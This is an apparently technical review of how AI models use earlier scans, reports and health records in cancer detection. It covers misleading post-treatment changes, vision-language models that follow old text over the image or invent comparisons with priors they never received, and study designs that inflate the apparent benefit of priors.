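Treatment can change a scan more than the disease does. Surgery can leave a scar that looks like an irregular tumour on a mammogram. Radiotherapy can inflame the lung and later leave dense scar tissue. Some immunotherapies can make a tumour swell temporarily as immune cells enter it, even though the treatment is working. A model that compares these scans with one from before treatment may misclassify these changes as new or growing cancer.

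The first scan taken after the early swelling from treatment has settled is often a better baseline. A surgical scar normally remains stable or shrinks after that, so later growth is a warning sign. The model needs the date and type of treatment to make this distinction. Past operations are not rare among women in screening; in Blum's study, 6.7% reported earlier breast surgery, including cosmetic operations and the removal of benign lumps.

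### Cancers that seem not to grow

An unchanged nodule is reassuring only if most cancers would have grown visibly in the time between the scans. Byrne and Hammer, cited by McCusker and colleagues, studied 76 lung cancers found by screening, with a median diameter of 10 mm. Only 7% had grown measurably after three months. If a nodule has a 10% chance of being cancer and every benign nodule looks stable, finding no growth after three months lowers that chance only to 9.4%. Solid cancers smaller than 6 mm may show no growth for two years or more.

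Ground-glass nodules, which look hazy and have no solid part, and part-solid nodules usually grow more slowly than solid ones. In the Korean study, the median doubling time was 248 days for solid cancers, 665 days for part-solid cancers and 648 days for ground-glass cancers. More than half of the part-solid cancers and more than half of the ground-glass cancers therefore grew too slowly to meet even Australia's 600-day limit. An 8 mm cancer with a doubling time of 650 days grows by 1.1 mm in a year, which is also less than the 1.5 mm limit for measurements by hand.

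ESTI accepts that some slow-growing cancers stay under observation because treating them immediately may harm patients without helping them live longer. Missing a change is therefore not always harmful, especially in an elderly patient with other serious illnesses.

*Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules* shows how much the result depends on the definition of growth. It covered only 115 nodules, so its percentages are imprecise.

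| Definition of growth | Cancers that counted as growing | Benign nodules that counted as growing |
|---|---|---|
| Volume up by at least 25% | 69.2% | 18.0% |
| Doubling time of 600 days or less | 61.5% | 12.4% |
| Diameter up by more than 1.5 mm | 42.3% | 3.4% |
| Doubling time of 300 days or less | 30.8% | 5.6% |

Even the most sensitive definition missed almost a third of the cancers. Percentage growth in volume and growth in diameter had nearly the same AUC (0.812 and 0.810), so the large difference between their results comes mostly from the cutoffs the researchers chose.

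How much a comparison can reveal also depends on the type of nodule. *Preoperative Changes of Lung Nodule on Computed Tomography* covers 1,185 surgically removed nodules. Of the 1,059 that were cancer, 781 (74%) had been stable before the operation. The table gives the share of stable nodules and the share of growing nodules that were cancer.

| Type of nodule | Cancer among stable nodules | Cancer among growing nodules |
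|---|---|---|
| Solid | 28 of 65 (43%) | 76 of 89 (85%) |
| Part-solid | 114 of 139 (82%) | 65 of 69 (94%) |
| Pure ground-glass | 639 of 681 (94%) | 137 of 142 (96%) |

Growth distinguished cancers from benign nodules fairly well among solid nodules, but hardly at all among pure ground-glass ones. These percentages do not apply to stable nodules in general, because surgeons presumably operated on the stable ones that looked suspicious for other reasons. They do show that a model should not lower its estimate of cancer risk by the same amount for every nodule that looks unchanged.

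A nodule that has not grown for two years can still grow later. *The long-term course of subsolid nodules and predictors of interval growth* reviews several studies of ground-glass and part-solid nodules. In one, by Takahashi and colleagues, 19 of 150 nodules grew, 6 of them after at least two years of stability. In another, by Kobayashi and colleagues, 29 of 108 grew, 4 of them after at least two stable years.

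A few findings are more suspicious if they stay the same. Most nodules inside the airways are mucus that soon clears, so the Australian protocol treats one that persists in a larger airway as high risk even if it has not grown. ESTI recommends further tests if a part-solid nodule whose solid part is at least 10 mm is unchanged after a month, because an infection would normally have started to clear by then.

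### Cancers already on the earlier scan

An earlier scan is a poor baseline if it already contains a cancer that everyone overlooked. In Google's mammography study, the model flagged 25.0% of the earlier mammograms of women whose cancer appeared between screening visits, and 25.1% of those of women whose cancer doctors found at the next visit, three years later. Some of these flags were false alarms in women who happened to develop cancer later. But in 58.1% of the flagged cases in the first group and 53.1% in the second, the model had marked the place where the cancer later appeared. This suggests that about one in seven of these cancers had left a sign on the earlier mammogram that software could locate.

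Many of those cancers would have grown within three years, so a comparison could still reveal them. The risk of false reassurance is greater with slow-growing cancers and shorter gaps between exams. In those cases, a model that compares the two exams may classify the spot as harmless because it was there last time and nobody called the woman back for more tests.

Lung nodules missed on an earlier scan can carry a higher risk of cancer than truly new ones. According to Prokop and colleagues, only 3% of all new nodules at the one-year scan in the NELSON trial were cancer. The figure was 22% for solid nodules of at least 30 cubic millimetres that radiologists found on the earlier scan when they looked again. A model that relies on the old report would count these nodules as new, while one that uses the old images might detect their steady growth.

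Cancers that begin in the airways or next to air-filled cysts are especially easy to overlook. McCusker and colleagues report that each type made up 22% of the cancers missed in NELSON. Models that follow only ordinary round nodules may miss them too.

### Slow growth over several scans

Comparing each scan only with the one before it can hide slow growth, because each change may be small enough to dismiss as measurement error. *Managing Persistent Subsolid Nodules in Lung Cancer* describes a 50-year-old man with a 3 mm ground-glass nodule. After three years it measured 4 mm, a difference that could have been measurement error, and after another three years it measured 6 mm.

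Growth can go undetected for longer in a larger nodule. An 8.0 mm nodule with a doubling time of 700 days measures 9.0 mm after one year, 10.2 mm after two and 11.5 mm after three, by which time its volume has almost tripled. But it never grows by more than 1.5 mm in a year, and its doubling time is above both the ESTI and the Australian limits.

Both guidelines have a rule for such cases. ESTI recommends calculating the doubling time from all available scans and referring the patient to a team of specialists once the diameter has increased by 5 mm in total. This nodule would take just over four years to grow that much. In Australia, a nodule counts as slowly growing if its volume rises by more than 25% over more than one interval between scans, even if its doubling time is above 600 days. This nodule gains about 44% a year, so with yearly scans it would meet that definition after two years.

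It is unclear how often a longitudinal model misses a cancer because it uses only the latest prior. In Aslani and colleagues' test, adding a third yearly scan raised the AUC by only 0.01, but the three scans covered just two years, which is too short to reveal the slowest-growing cancers. Using an older prior instead is not always safe, because the gap between scans may be longer than any in the model's training data. The Radboud nodule model, for example, was trained only on gaps of up to two years.

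## What do vision-language models get wrong when given earlier scans or reports?

Vision-language models can use a patient's old reports as well as old scans, but their answers often depend more on the text than on the image. In a September 2026 test on chest X-rays, the medical model MedGemma-27B changed its answer after 21% of image swaps when it had no report, and after 4% when it had one. General-purpose models also often get the direction of a change wrong, and some describe comparisons with scans they never received. Models trained to compare scans do better. Most of this research uses chest X-rays or brain MRI, so it is only indirect evidence about finding cancer.

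### Why text can outweigh an image

A model's input doesn't necessarily identify the current image as the best evidence. Suppose the last report noted no fluid around the lungs, but today's chest X-ray shows a little. If a doctor asks about fluid, the model can find an answer in the old report, but to answer correctly, it must detect a slight change in shading at the bottom of the image.

Some fine detail is lost before the model can use it. *Modalens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedGemma-27B resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels and turns it into 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers about 56 by 56 pixels, and a small lung nodule may fill only part of that area.

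Training can also encourage a model to rely on old text. Patel and Liu (2026) point out in *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* that follow-up reports often repeat earlier findings. A model trained to write these reports can often get the wording right by copying.

Even the newest models rely on the image less than their accuracy suggests. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) asked nine commercial models yes/no questions, such as whether an image showed a polyp. The models were right on 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion. After software erased the lesion and filled the gap with similar tissue, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of the images. On a separate set of images, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still reported 32% to 42% of the erased lesions.

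Erasing a lesion from an image can leave traces, but the nine models gave the same wrong answer 43% of the time on 20 images where specialists agreed that the lesion was gone. These models had no patient history. The wording of the question, which named the finding, and the surrounding tissue may have been enough to make them answer yes.

### Following the text against the image

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays. Half were normal, and half showed one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The models had to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, not to find cancer. The researchers then replaced each patient's report with one from another patient whose X-ray had the opposite result. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

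| Model | Image and matching report | Report only | Image only | Image and contradictory report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 did no better with the image and the report than with the report alone. When the image and report conflicted, its answer matched the image only 18% of the time. Google's medical models did slightly better, at 28% for MedGemma and 26% for MedGemma 1.5. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

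A negative flip is a case that a model gets right before some context is added and wrong afterwards. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, so at least 65 of every 83 correct answers, or 78%, became wrong. (Restrepo and colleagues report a negative flip rate of 62%. By their own formula this is a share of the originally correct answers, but that would leave GPT-5 with an accuracy of at least 32%, so the two figures do not agree.)

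This experiment exaggerates the danger of using a patient's own old reports, because the contradictory text came from a different person. A doctor given the wrong patient's report might also be misled. The correct answers also came from software that had labelled the original reports, so the matching report nearly contained the answers. Still, the results show that these models rarely answer from the image when the text contradicts it.

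Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues came closer to testing an outdated report. They asked MedGemma-27B a set of 14 yes/no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays. They then replaced the X-ray with one from another visit, almost always the same patient's, and left the report unchanged. The model's answer changed in 4.26% of trials when it was given the report and 20.94% when it wasn't.

Many findings are the same at both visits, so an unchanged answer is often correct. But in a version of the test that included the report and used a slightly different prompt, the model changed its answer in 4.3% of trials where the finding had changed and 4.8% of trials where it had not. These few changes therefore had little to do with changes in the patient. In a smaller version with one question per X-ray, warning the model that the report might be wrong had no measurable effect.

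Removing the report does not solve the problem. Three other models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and LLaVA-NeXT, also changed their answers more often without the report, but their answers from the image alone were no better than chance. They had become more sensitive to the image without becoming more accurate.

Training can make a model more resistant to misleading text. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Neuro-VL, on nearly a million brain scans and other head and neck exams. Some of the training examples taught it to correct false assumptions in a question. The researchers then tested it on 246 MRI exams that showed either a glioma (a type of brain tumour) or stroke damage.

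| Diagnosis in the prompt | GPT-5.4 correct | Neuro-VL correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 99.6% | 95.1% |
| Wrong | 44.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.4's near-perfect result in the first row is partly due to the hint. In a related test, the prompt described symptoms, supposed earlier scan findings or a suspected disease. When this background pointed to the wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.4 was still right in 70% to 86% of cases, depending on the type of background, and Neuro-VL was right in 87% to 96%. Such background misled GPT-5.4 less than a wrong diagnosis in the question did.

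### Irrelevant history

A hospital system that automatically adds a patient's records to the prompt may include reports irrelevant to the current question. Restrepo and colleagues simulated this by adding up to five GPT-5-written reports to each chest X-ray case. The reports were dated 3 to 12 months before the current exam and covered the brain, abdomen, wrist, knee and chest.

With five reports added, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5. It fell less for the original MedGemma (0.84 to 0.80), GPT-5 (0.86 to 0.84) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.86 to 0.85). The negative flip rate reached 21% for Janus-Pro, a small open model, but was below 3% for GPT-5 and about 1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

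These synthetic reports were a harder test than most real histories. Every added report was normal when the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. The old chest X-ray report was not really irrelevant, because it directly contradicted the current result. The drop therefore reflects both distraction and contradiction.

The prompt also still contained the current report, so GPT-5 could find the right answer there and ignore the older documents. This helps explain why it lost only 0.02 here but 0.65 in the test with contradictory text. That ability is useful, but the result does not show that GPT-5 would rely on a new image over an old report before a new report is written, as is usually the case when a radiologist starts to read a scan.

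### Getting the direction of change wrong

*How Good are Foundation Models in Longitudinal MRI Disease Progression Reasoning?* (Al Ghallabi, Thawkar and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,920 questions about 890 patients. Most of the benchmark concerns brain tumours: 41% glioblastoma (an aggressive brain cancer), 31% cancer that had spread to the brain, and 14% vestibular schwannoma (a benign tumour). The other 14% concerns diseases such as Alzheimer's.

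The researchers tested 16 models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, four versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3, InternVL3.5, three versions of Qwen3-VL, two of Llama 4 and three of MedGemma. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Correct final answers | Direction of change correct | Visits described in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 35.2% | 74% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 49% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 32.2% | 68% | 92% |
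| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.3% | 47% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.2% | 64% | 86% |
| MedGemma-4B | 23.5% | 42% | 85% |
| MedGemma-27B | 19.1% | 52% | 65% |

No model scored above 35.2% overall, and scores for identifying the direction of change ranged from 42% to 74%. Gemini 3 Flash always described the visits in the right order but got the direction wrong more often than right. Al Ghallabi and colleagues may be too generous in concluding that models handle the order of events reliably. In a separate test on glioblastoma scans, in which one AI agent described the images and another answered the questions, six models scored only 38% to 72% on a task about order.

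The limited images may partly explain the low overall accuracy. The models received only 9 to 12 flat slices from each visit instead of the full scans, and a tumour's growth can be hard to judge from a few slices, even for a model that compares them well. The accuracy is also hard to compare with guessing, because the questions mix open answers, multiple choice and yes/no.

Chest X-rays avoid the problem of missing slices because each is a single flat image. In *LoMeVQA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models two X-rays of the same patient and asked whether a finding was improving, stable or worsening. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. GPT-5 scored 47.4%, and the best model without special training, Lingshu-32B, scored 54.8%. After Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on similar questions, its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 70.2%.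 On another set of chest X-ray questions, the same training raised its accuracy only from 38.7% to 49.1%, so much of the improvement was specific to the first test.

### Swapping the order of the scans

A model can correctly identify worsening or improvement without comparing the images, because the earlier report often contains clues about what will happen next. Patel and Liu tested this with BrainDiff, which they had trained to write follow-up reports from two brain MRI exams and the earlier report. They selected 955 pairs of exams for which the radiologist's report indicated worsening or improvement, and swapped the two exams without changing the earlier report.

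BrainDiff's AUC for telling worsening from improvement was 0.714 with the exams in the right order and 0.409 with them swapped. If BrainDiff had ignored the images, the swap would not have changed the AUC. If it had relied only on the difference between the two exams, the swap would have reversed every answer and reduced the AUC to 1 − 0.714, or 0.286. The images therefore clearly influenced the answers, but they were probably not the only influence.

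Some of the drop may not come from comparing exams. A version of the model that received only the current exam dropped from 0.646 to 0.532 when the researchers gave it the earlier exam instead of the current one. The full model's score dropped much more, which suggests that it does use both exams. A hospital could run the same check on its own patients.

Patel and Liu also trained versions with fewer inputs. They scored how well the generated reports agreed with the radiologists' reports about whether anything was new, worse, better or gone. The score is a correlation, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

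| Input | Agreement on type of change | AUC for worsening or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report, copied unchanged | 0.032 | not reported |
| Earlier report | 0.158 | not reported |
| Earlier report and current exam | 0.226 | 0.646 |
| Earlier report and both exams | 0.236 | 0.714 |

A model given only the earlier report reached two-thirds of the full model's score, even though the researchers had removed nearly all the language about change from the report. Presumably, some changes are more likely than others when a report describes an aggressive tumour or recent surgery. Researchers who add an old report and an old scan together could therefore credit the scan with a gain that comes mostly from the report.

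Adding the earlier exam significantly improved the AUC for direction, but it raised the agreement score by only 0.010, which could be chance. The share of worsening that the model correctly reported also fell, from 51% to 45%.

BrainDiff still did better than general models on the main test set, scoring 0.266 for agreement, compared with 0.139 or less for the untrained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on the same exams reached 0.230, so training on the task explains much of BrainDiff's lead. Patel and Liu used software to extract the changes from the reports, and no radiologist checked the software's labels for brain MRI.

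### Comparisons with scans that were never supplied

A model can also report a change, or the absence of one, when it has only one scan. A phrase such as "no interval change" is then a false statement about the patient's history. If the model writes that a lung nodule is unchanged, a doctor may take this as evidence that the nodule is benign.

The error comes from the training data. Radiologists usually have the older scans when they write their reports, so the reports are full of comparisons. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained on these reports without the older scans learns to reproduce phrases such as "new from prior exam". The prompt can also cause the error. *CCD* (2025) gives an example in which the clinical notes mention earlier chest X-rays but the model receives only one current image.

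*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 76% of the training reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports, refer to earlier exams. In 2022, Ramesh and colleagues removed or rewrote these references and retrained the model, which then invented fewer comparisons. But Li and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can no longer describe a real change when it does have an earlier scan.

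Their own method leaves the trained model as it is. They collected pairs of reports on the same image, one with references to the past and one without, and recorded how the model's internal numbers differed between the two. From these differences they computed a direction that represents the language of comparison. They then adjusted the model's internal numbers along that direction while it was writing:

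new internal state = old internal state + strength × direction

The strength sets how strongly the adjustment steers the model away from this language. Because the adjustment acts only while the model is writing, a hospital could switch it off for patients who do have earlier scans.

On MIMIC-CXR, the method lowered a score for the probability of invented history from 0.237 to 0.189, about a fifth. It also raised a separate score for correct findings from 0.224 to 0.321, so the model did not reduce invented history by leaving out real findings. The method lowered the first score by up to 37% on other datasets, but it was less effective in LLaVA-Med, a model with a different structure.

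Zhao and colleagues found a related error while developing Neuro-VL, which sometimes described types of scan it had not received. They trained it to begin each answer by listing the scans it had been given, and its statements about specific images became more accurate. This listing step might also reduce invented comparisons, but they did not test this separately.

### Models built for comparison

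TALON, the chest X-ray model from Sun and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that a longer history can help a report-writing model. The researchers ran the same trained model with different amounts of history on 1,920 exams of patients who had at least five earlier ones. The F1, a score for including the right findings, rose slightly from 0.548 with one earlier X-ray to 0.549 with three and 0.553 with five.

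The old text's contribution is harder to measure because TALON receives the most recent earlier report by two routes. Blocking one lowered the F1 on the full test set from 0.525 to 0.512. Blocking the other, which also carries the reason for the exam, lowered it to 0.518. Neither change removed the old text completely. But TALON repeated less of the earlier report than radiologists did, so copying does not explain its results.

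A longer history can prevent a false alarm, as in one patient with long-standing scarring at the base of the right lung. PriorRG, a competing model that uses only one earlier exam, described a new patch that might be pneumonia. TALON, given five earlier X-rays covering almost four years, correctly identified scarring and partly collapsed lung tissue and did not report pneumonia. In another patient, TALON correctly reported a new area of pneumonia but also mentioned a small amount of fluid that was not in the radiologist's report.

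However, F1 mainly counts which findings a report includes, so a report can score well and still get a change wrong. Another common score, based on matching medical terms, has the same weakness. When Patel and Liu tested it on brain MRI reports, it gave higher scores to reports with a wrong change than to correctly reworded ones in more than 99% of comparisons. TALON's scores therefore show that history helps it find abnormalities, but they are weak evidence of how well it describes change.

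Neuro-VL-Longitudinal, a version of Neuro-VL that Zhao and colleagues trained on pairs of exams, was tested on identifying changes between exams. In the main tests, it received the current and earlier images but not the earlier report, so it could not copy answers from that report.

| Question | Neuro-VL-Longitudinal | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|
| How has the finding changed? | 87.5% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
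| What course is the disease taking? | 96.9% | 86.5% (GPT-5.4) |
| What treatment took place between the exams? | 80.3% | 68.9% (Gemma 4) |

These scores are much higher than those on Al Ghallabi and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-5.2 answered only 21.2% of questions correctly. GPT-5.4 is newer, but the tests also differ. Zhao and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and supplied every slice of each scan. Multiple choice makes guessing easier, and the wording of the options may give clues. Without a version of the test that leaves out the images, it is unclear how much any such clues helped.

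Measuring a tumour is harder for these models than choosing the right description. Neuro-VL-Longitudinal estimated the size of brain tumours from single exams with an average error of 7 to 9 mm in each direction. A tumour could grow by several millimetres between visits without the two estimates reliably showing it, so a doctor still needs proper measurements to follow it.

### Long records of one cancer

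*NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests how models use the records of patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which begins behind the nose. One part of the benchmark has 305 questions about 100 patients, set at points in their care such as a new scan result, a side effect or a recurrence. The history is in text, so the models do not have to interpret scans. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 87.9% of these questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 85.2% and GPT-5.1 75.7%.

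The researchers then gave 20 models the same records in two forms, one a full history in date order and the other undated and grouped by content. Accuracy was higher with the dated history for 14 of the 20 models, including gains of 4.9 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 3.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero for 19 of the 20, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

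Both versions contained the same facts, so this test shows that dates and order added little for most models. It does not measure whether the earlier records themselves were useful. Dates may matter more when a question depends on how fast something changed.

A small average gain can also hide many changes in individual answers. With the dated history, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 22 questions that it got wrong with the undated version, but it got 19 others wrong that it had answered correctly with the undated version (negative flips). Its accuracy rose by 1 percentage point, but the share of patients for whom it answered every question correctly fell by 1 point.

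The same models were much weaker at interpreting scans. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 31.0% of 400 cases when judging from MRI how far the original tumour had spread locally, compared with the 37.5% it would have got right by always giving the most common answer.

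## Can the design of a study create a false benefit?

Yes, it can. Earlier scans and tests also contain clues about why they were done, such as how regularly someone attends screening or how worried a doctor was. A longitudinal model can use these clues to outperform a single-exam model without comparing the exams. The choice of patients and dates can also make both kinds of model look better than they would be in a clinic.

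### A model that never looks at an image

In an invented screening programme of 10,000 people, 80 have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a prior | 40 | 7,960 | 0.5% |
| Has no prior | 40 | 1,960 | 2% |

Suppose a model checks only whether a prior exists, and gives everyone without one the higher score. To find its AUC, pair a random person with cancer with a random person without it. In 40% of pairs, only the person with cancer lacks a prior, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 10%, only the cancer-free person lacks one, and the model is wrong. The other 50% are ties, which count as half:

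AUC = 0.40 + (0.50 ÷ 2) = 0.65

If a single-exam model with an AUC of 0.80 from the images alone is given the same clue, and its scores form bell curves with the same spread, its AUC rises to about 0.83. A study could report this as a gain of 0.03 from using priors, although the model compared no images. Reporting results separately for people with and without a prior would expose the error, because the AUC is still 0.80 in each group.

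Real differences in cancer rates are usually smaller. With the rates from Taiwan's programme (7.4 cancers per 1,000 women at first visits and 4.9 at later ones), knowing only whether a woman had priors would give an AUC of 0.54. Adding this clue to the single-exam model would raise its AUC by about 0.003, which is as large as LongiMam's best gain. LongiMam could not have used the clue, since every woman in its test had four priors, but women in NYU Langone's dataset averaged fewer than two exams each, so some had no priors. Separate results for women with and without priors would show whether the clue contributed to the gain of 0.01 to 0.02 on that dataset.

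The absence of earlier scans is informative because people at a first screen have more cancer. But a clinic can tell from its appointment records who is attending a first screen, and the link may not hold at another hospital, where people may lack earlier scans only because they have recently moved.

### Clues in the number and timing of tests

*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, a 2026 statistics paper, distinguishes two ways health records reveal how ill someone is. The first, called informative presence, is that sicker patients visit more often. The second, called informative observation, is that a clinician decides at each visit whether to order a test.

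*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* measured how well a model could predict from the testing pattern alone. The full model, which used the blood test results, had an average AUC of 0.734. A model given only the number of tests and the period they covered reached 0.649. When the researchers swapped the test types, so that a sodium value might appear as a haemoglobin value, the full model's AUC fell to 0.57. The full model therefore depended mostly on the test results, although the testing pattern alone was informative.

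This kind of clue favours the longitudinal model if the single-exam model receives no information about the number or dates of tests. The length of a record can have the same effect. Moglia and colleagues warn that people with cancer may have shorter histories because researchers cut their records off at diagnosis. If a model fills the missing part with zeros, it can learn to recognise cancer from the number of zeros.

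Gaps in a record can also be informative. In *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Mendes, Pereira and colleagues (2026) predicted the survival of lung cancer patients from clinical data. Their model had an AUC of 0.669 when a placeholder marked each missing value, and 0.652 when the model ignored missing values. They suggest that the first version learned from the pattern of gaps, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

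### Tests ordered because a doctor was worried

A short gap between scans can mean that a doctor was worried. A model that receives the scan dates can raise its risk score because of the short gap alone, which makes comparing the images seem more useful than it is. The LongiMam study limited this problem by excluding women whose visits were less than nine months apart.

The clue in the invented example can also point the other way. In Burnside and colleagues' diagnostic exams, radiologists found cancer far more often when they compared new images with old ones, possibly because they tried harder to obtain old films in worrying cases. A model trained on such exams could learn that having an earlier image is a sign of cancer, while one trained on screening exams could learn the opposite.

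In the blood-test study, some of the last tests before a complication may have been part of the investigation that led to its diagnosis. The researchers therefore left out complications recorded within 90 days of the last test. The AUC for predicting deaths did not change, but for the other groups of complications it fell by 0.03 to 0.06. Some of that drop occurred because the rule also removed patients whose complications kept coming back.

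### How researchers choose the patients

Longitudinal studies often require a minimum number of visits. The LongiMam study, for example, required five. In a screening programme, this selects people who attend regularly. A gain measured in this group probably overstates the average benefit for the whole programme, where many people have one earlier scan or none.

In hospital records, the same kind of rule selects sicker people. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients. Selecting sicker people could bias the measured gain in either direction, because frequent tests make a trend easier to see, but a comparison group with many sick people makes cancer harder to pick out.

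Patients with long records can also supply too many of the test cases. In the blood-test study, the AUC for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, was 0.71 when each patient could contribute up to 20 sequences of tests and 0.62 when the limit was 10. All 21 sequences that preceded this diagnosis came from four patients, and one patient supplied nine of them.

Balanced samples, with as many cancer patients as healthy people, can also make a model's positive results look more reliable than they would be in screening. Suppose a model flags 80% of people with cancer and 10% of people without it. In a balanced sample, 89% of the people it flags have cancer. In LongiMam's study population, where 2.5% of the women had cancer, only 17% would. The AUC does not depend on the proportion of people with cancer, but it does depend on which people the researchers choose.

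LRP-NET's balanced sample of 200 women included too few with extremely dense breasts, according to *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms*. Cancers are harder to see in such breasts, so including too few of these women probably raises the AUC. The effect may have been small here, since LongiMam reached similar AUCs from earlier mammograms alone in a more realistic population.

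Using only earlier scans that doctors had judged free of cancer probably understates the benefit. LongiMam's developers did this, as did Thrun and colleagues in *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories*. This rule can leave out women with a suspicious spot that doctors are watching, and whether a spot has grown or stayed stable may matter most for these women.

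The LongiMam study also required each cancer-free woman's current exam to be followed by another normal one. This makes it more certain that these women were cancer-free, but it removes some of the doubtful cases that clinics see. It probably makes the model look better both with and without priors and has little effect on the difference between them.

### Records that run up to the diagnosis

Researchers often start from the date of diagnosis and count backwards. A doctor cannot do this, because nobody knows that a patient is three months away from a diagnosis. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) used childbirth, where the timing is well understood, to demonstrate the problem. Their data were insurance claims from 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 who did not.

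One set of models learned from a month of records taken three months before each birth, when the mothers were already well into pregnancy. These models did well on other records chosen in the same way, but far worse at predicting the year's births from January's records. For many births from October to December, they predicted no birth with high confidence, because those mothers had few or no signs of pregnancy in January.

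Performance fell most for the more complex model, a recurrent network. It beat logistic regression, a much simpler method, on the records dated backwards from birth, but did worse than logistic regression on the January records. A longitudinal model with more inputs could gain an unfair lead over a simpler one in the same way.

Hospital data show a similar effect. *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (2018) reports an AUC of 0.963 for predicting deaths in hospital when the researchers set the prediction time by counting back from death or discharge. The model did significantly worse when it predicted 12 hours after admission.

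In the last months before a cancer diagnosis, patients may already have symptoms and tests that point to the disease. *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* reports an AUC of 0.908 for predicting cancer within a year and 0.879 within three years. At one threshold, the model flagged 8% of the cancers diagnosed about a year later and 4% of those diagnosed about three years later.

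The effect differs between cancers. Zeng and colleagues varied the gap between the last data given to TrajOnco and the diagnosis from six months to five years. Shortening the gap from a year to six months clearly helped with colorectal cancer but hardly at all with lung cancer.

Leaving out the last months of records before diagnosis helps, but does not make the prediction date realistic. *PANCDetect*, a model for pancreatic cancer, ignores the last 6 to 60 months before diagnosis. For people without cancer, it counts back from the end of their records instead. A doctor seeing a patient knows neither the date of diagnosis nor the date the records will end, and the two may fall at different points in a person's care.

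### What a fixed date changes

Mendes and colleagues tested the choice of date directly in October 2026. Their models predicted how long patients would survive after a diagnosis of lung or stomach cancer, so the study does not concern detection. They compared predictions that used all data up to each patient's last recorded event with predictions that used only what was known one year after diagnosis.

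| Cancer | Prediction from | C-index | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | Last recorded event | 0.855 | 0.885 |
| Stomach | One year after diagnosis | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Lung | Last recorded event | 0.681 | 0.577 |
| Lung | One year after diagnosis | 0.646 | 0.441 |

The stomach cancer model's C-index fell by 0.10, which is more than most of the gains from prior exams in the scan studies. The last event may be a treatment given shortly before death, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A doctor who sees the same treatment in a patient's record does not know that it will be the last entry.

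The two tests also included different patients, so the drop does not measure this bias alone. The one-year test included only patients still alive at that point, 202 of 274 with stomach cancer and 534 of 671 with lung cancer. Those who had died early were probably among the easiest to identify as high-risk. To isolate the effect of the date, the researchers would need to make both predictions for the same patients.

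Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from a date that a doctor could know at the time, such as a birthday or the start of a year. For mammography, researchers could take every woman screened in 2020, make a prediction from that exam and follow them all for five years. Researchers who must start from the diagnosis can look back by a random interval that sometimes reaches back to before the first signs of disease. They can also take several periods from each patient's history and weight them to match how common the disease is.

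### A fair with-and-without test

A study that measures the value of priors needs five things:

- It scores the same patients with and without their priors, using the same images, labels and follow-up.
- It trains a separate single-exam model for the "without" condition, because a longitudinal model may do badly when researchers simply hide its priors.
- It gives both models equal training effort, including the same encoder, the same amount of tuning and the same facts about the patient.
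- It predicts from a date that a doctor would know, and uses nothing recorded later.
- It reports results separately for people with and without priors.

A third model, given the number and dates of the priors but not their contents, can separate the benefit of comparison from the effect of hidden clues. In the invented example, this model would reach 0.83, so a longitudinal model would have to score higher to show that the old images helped.

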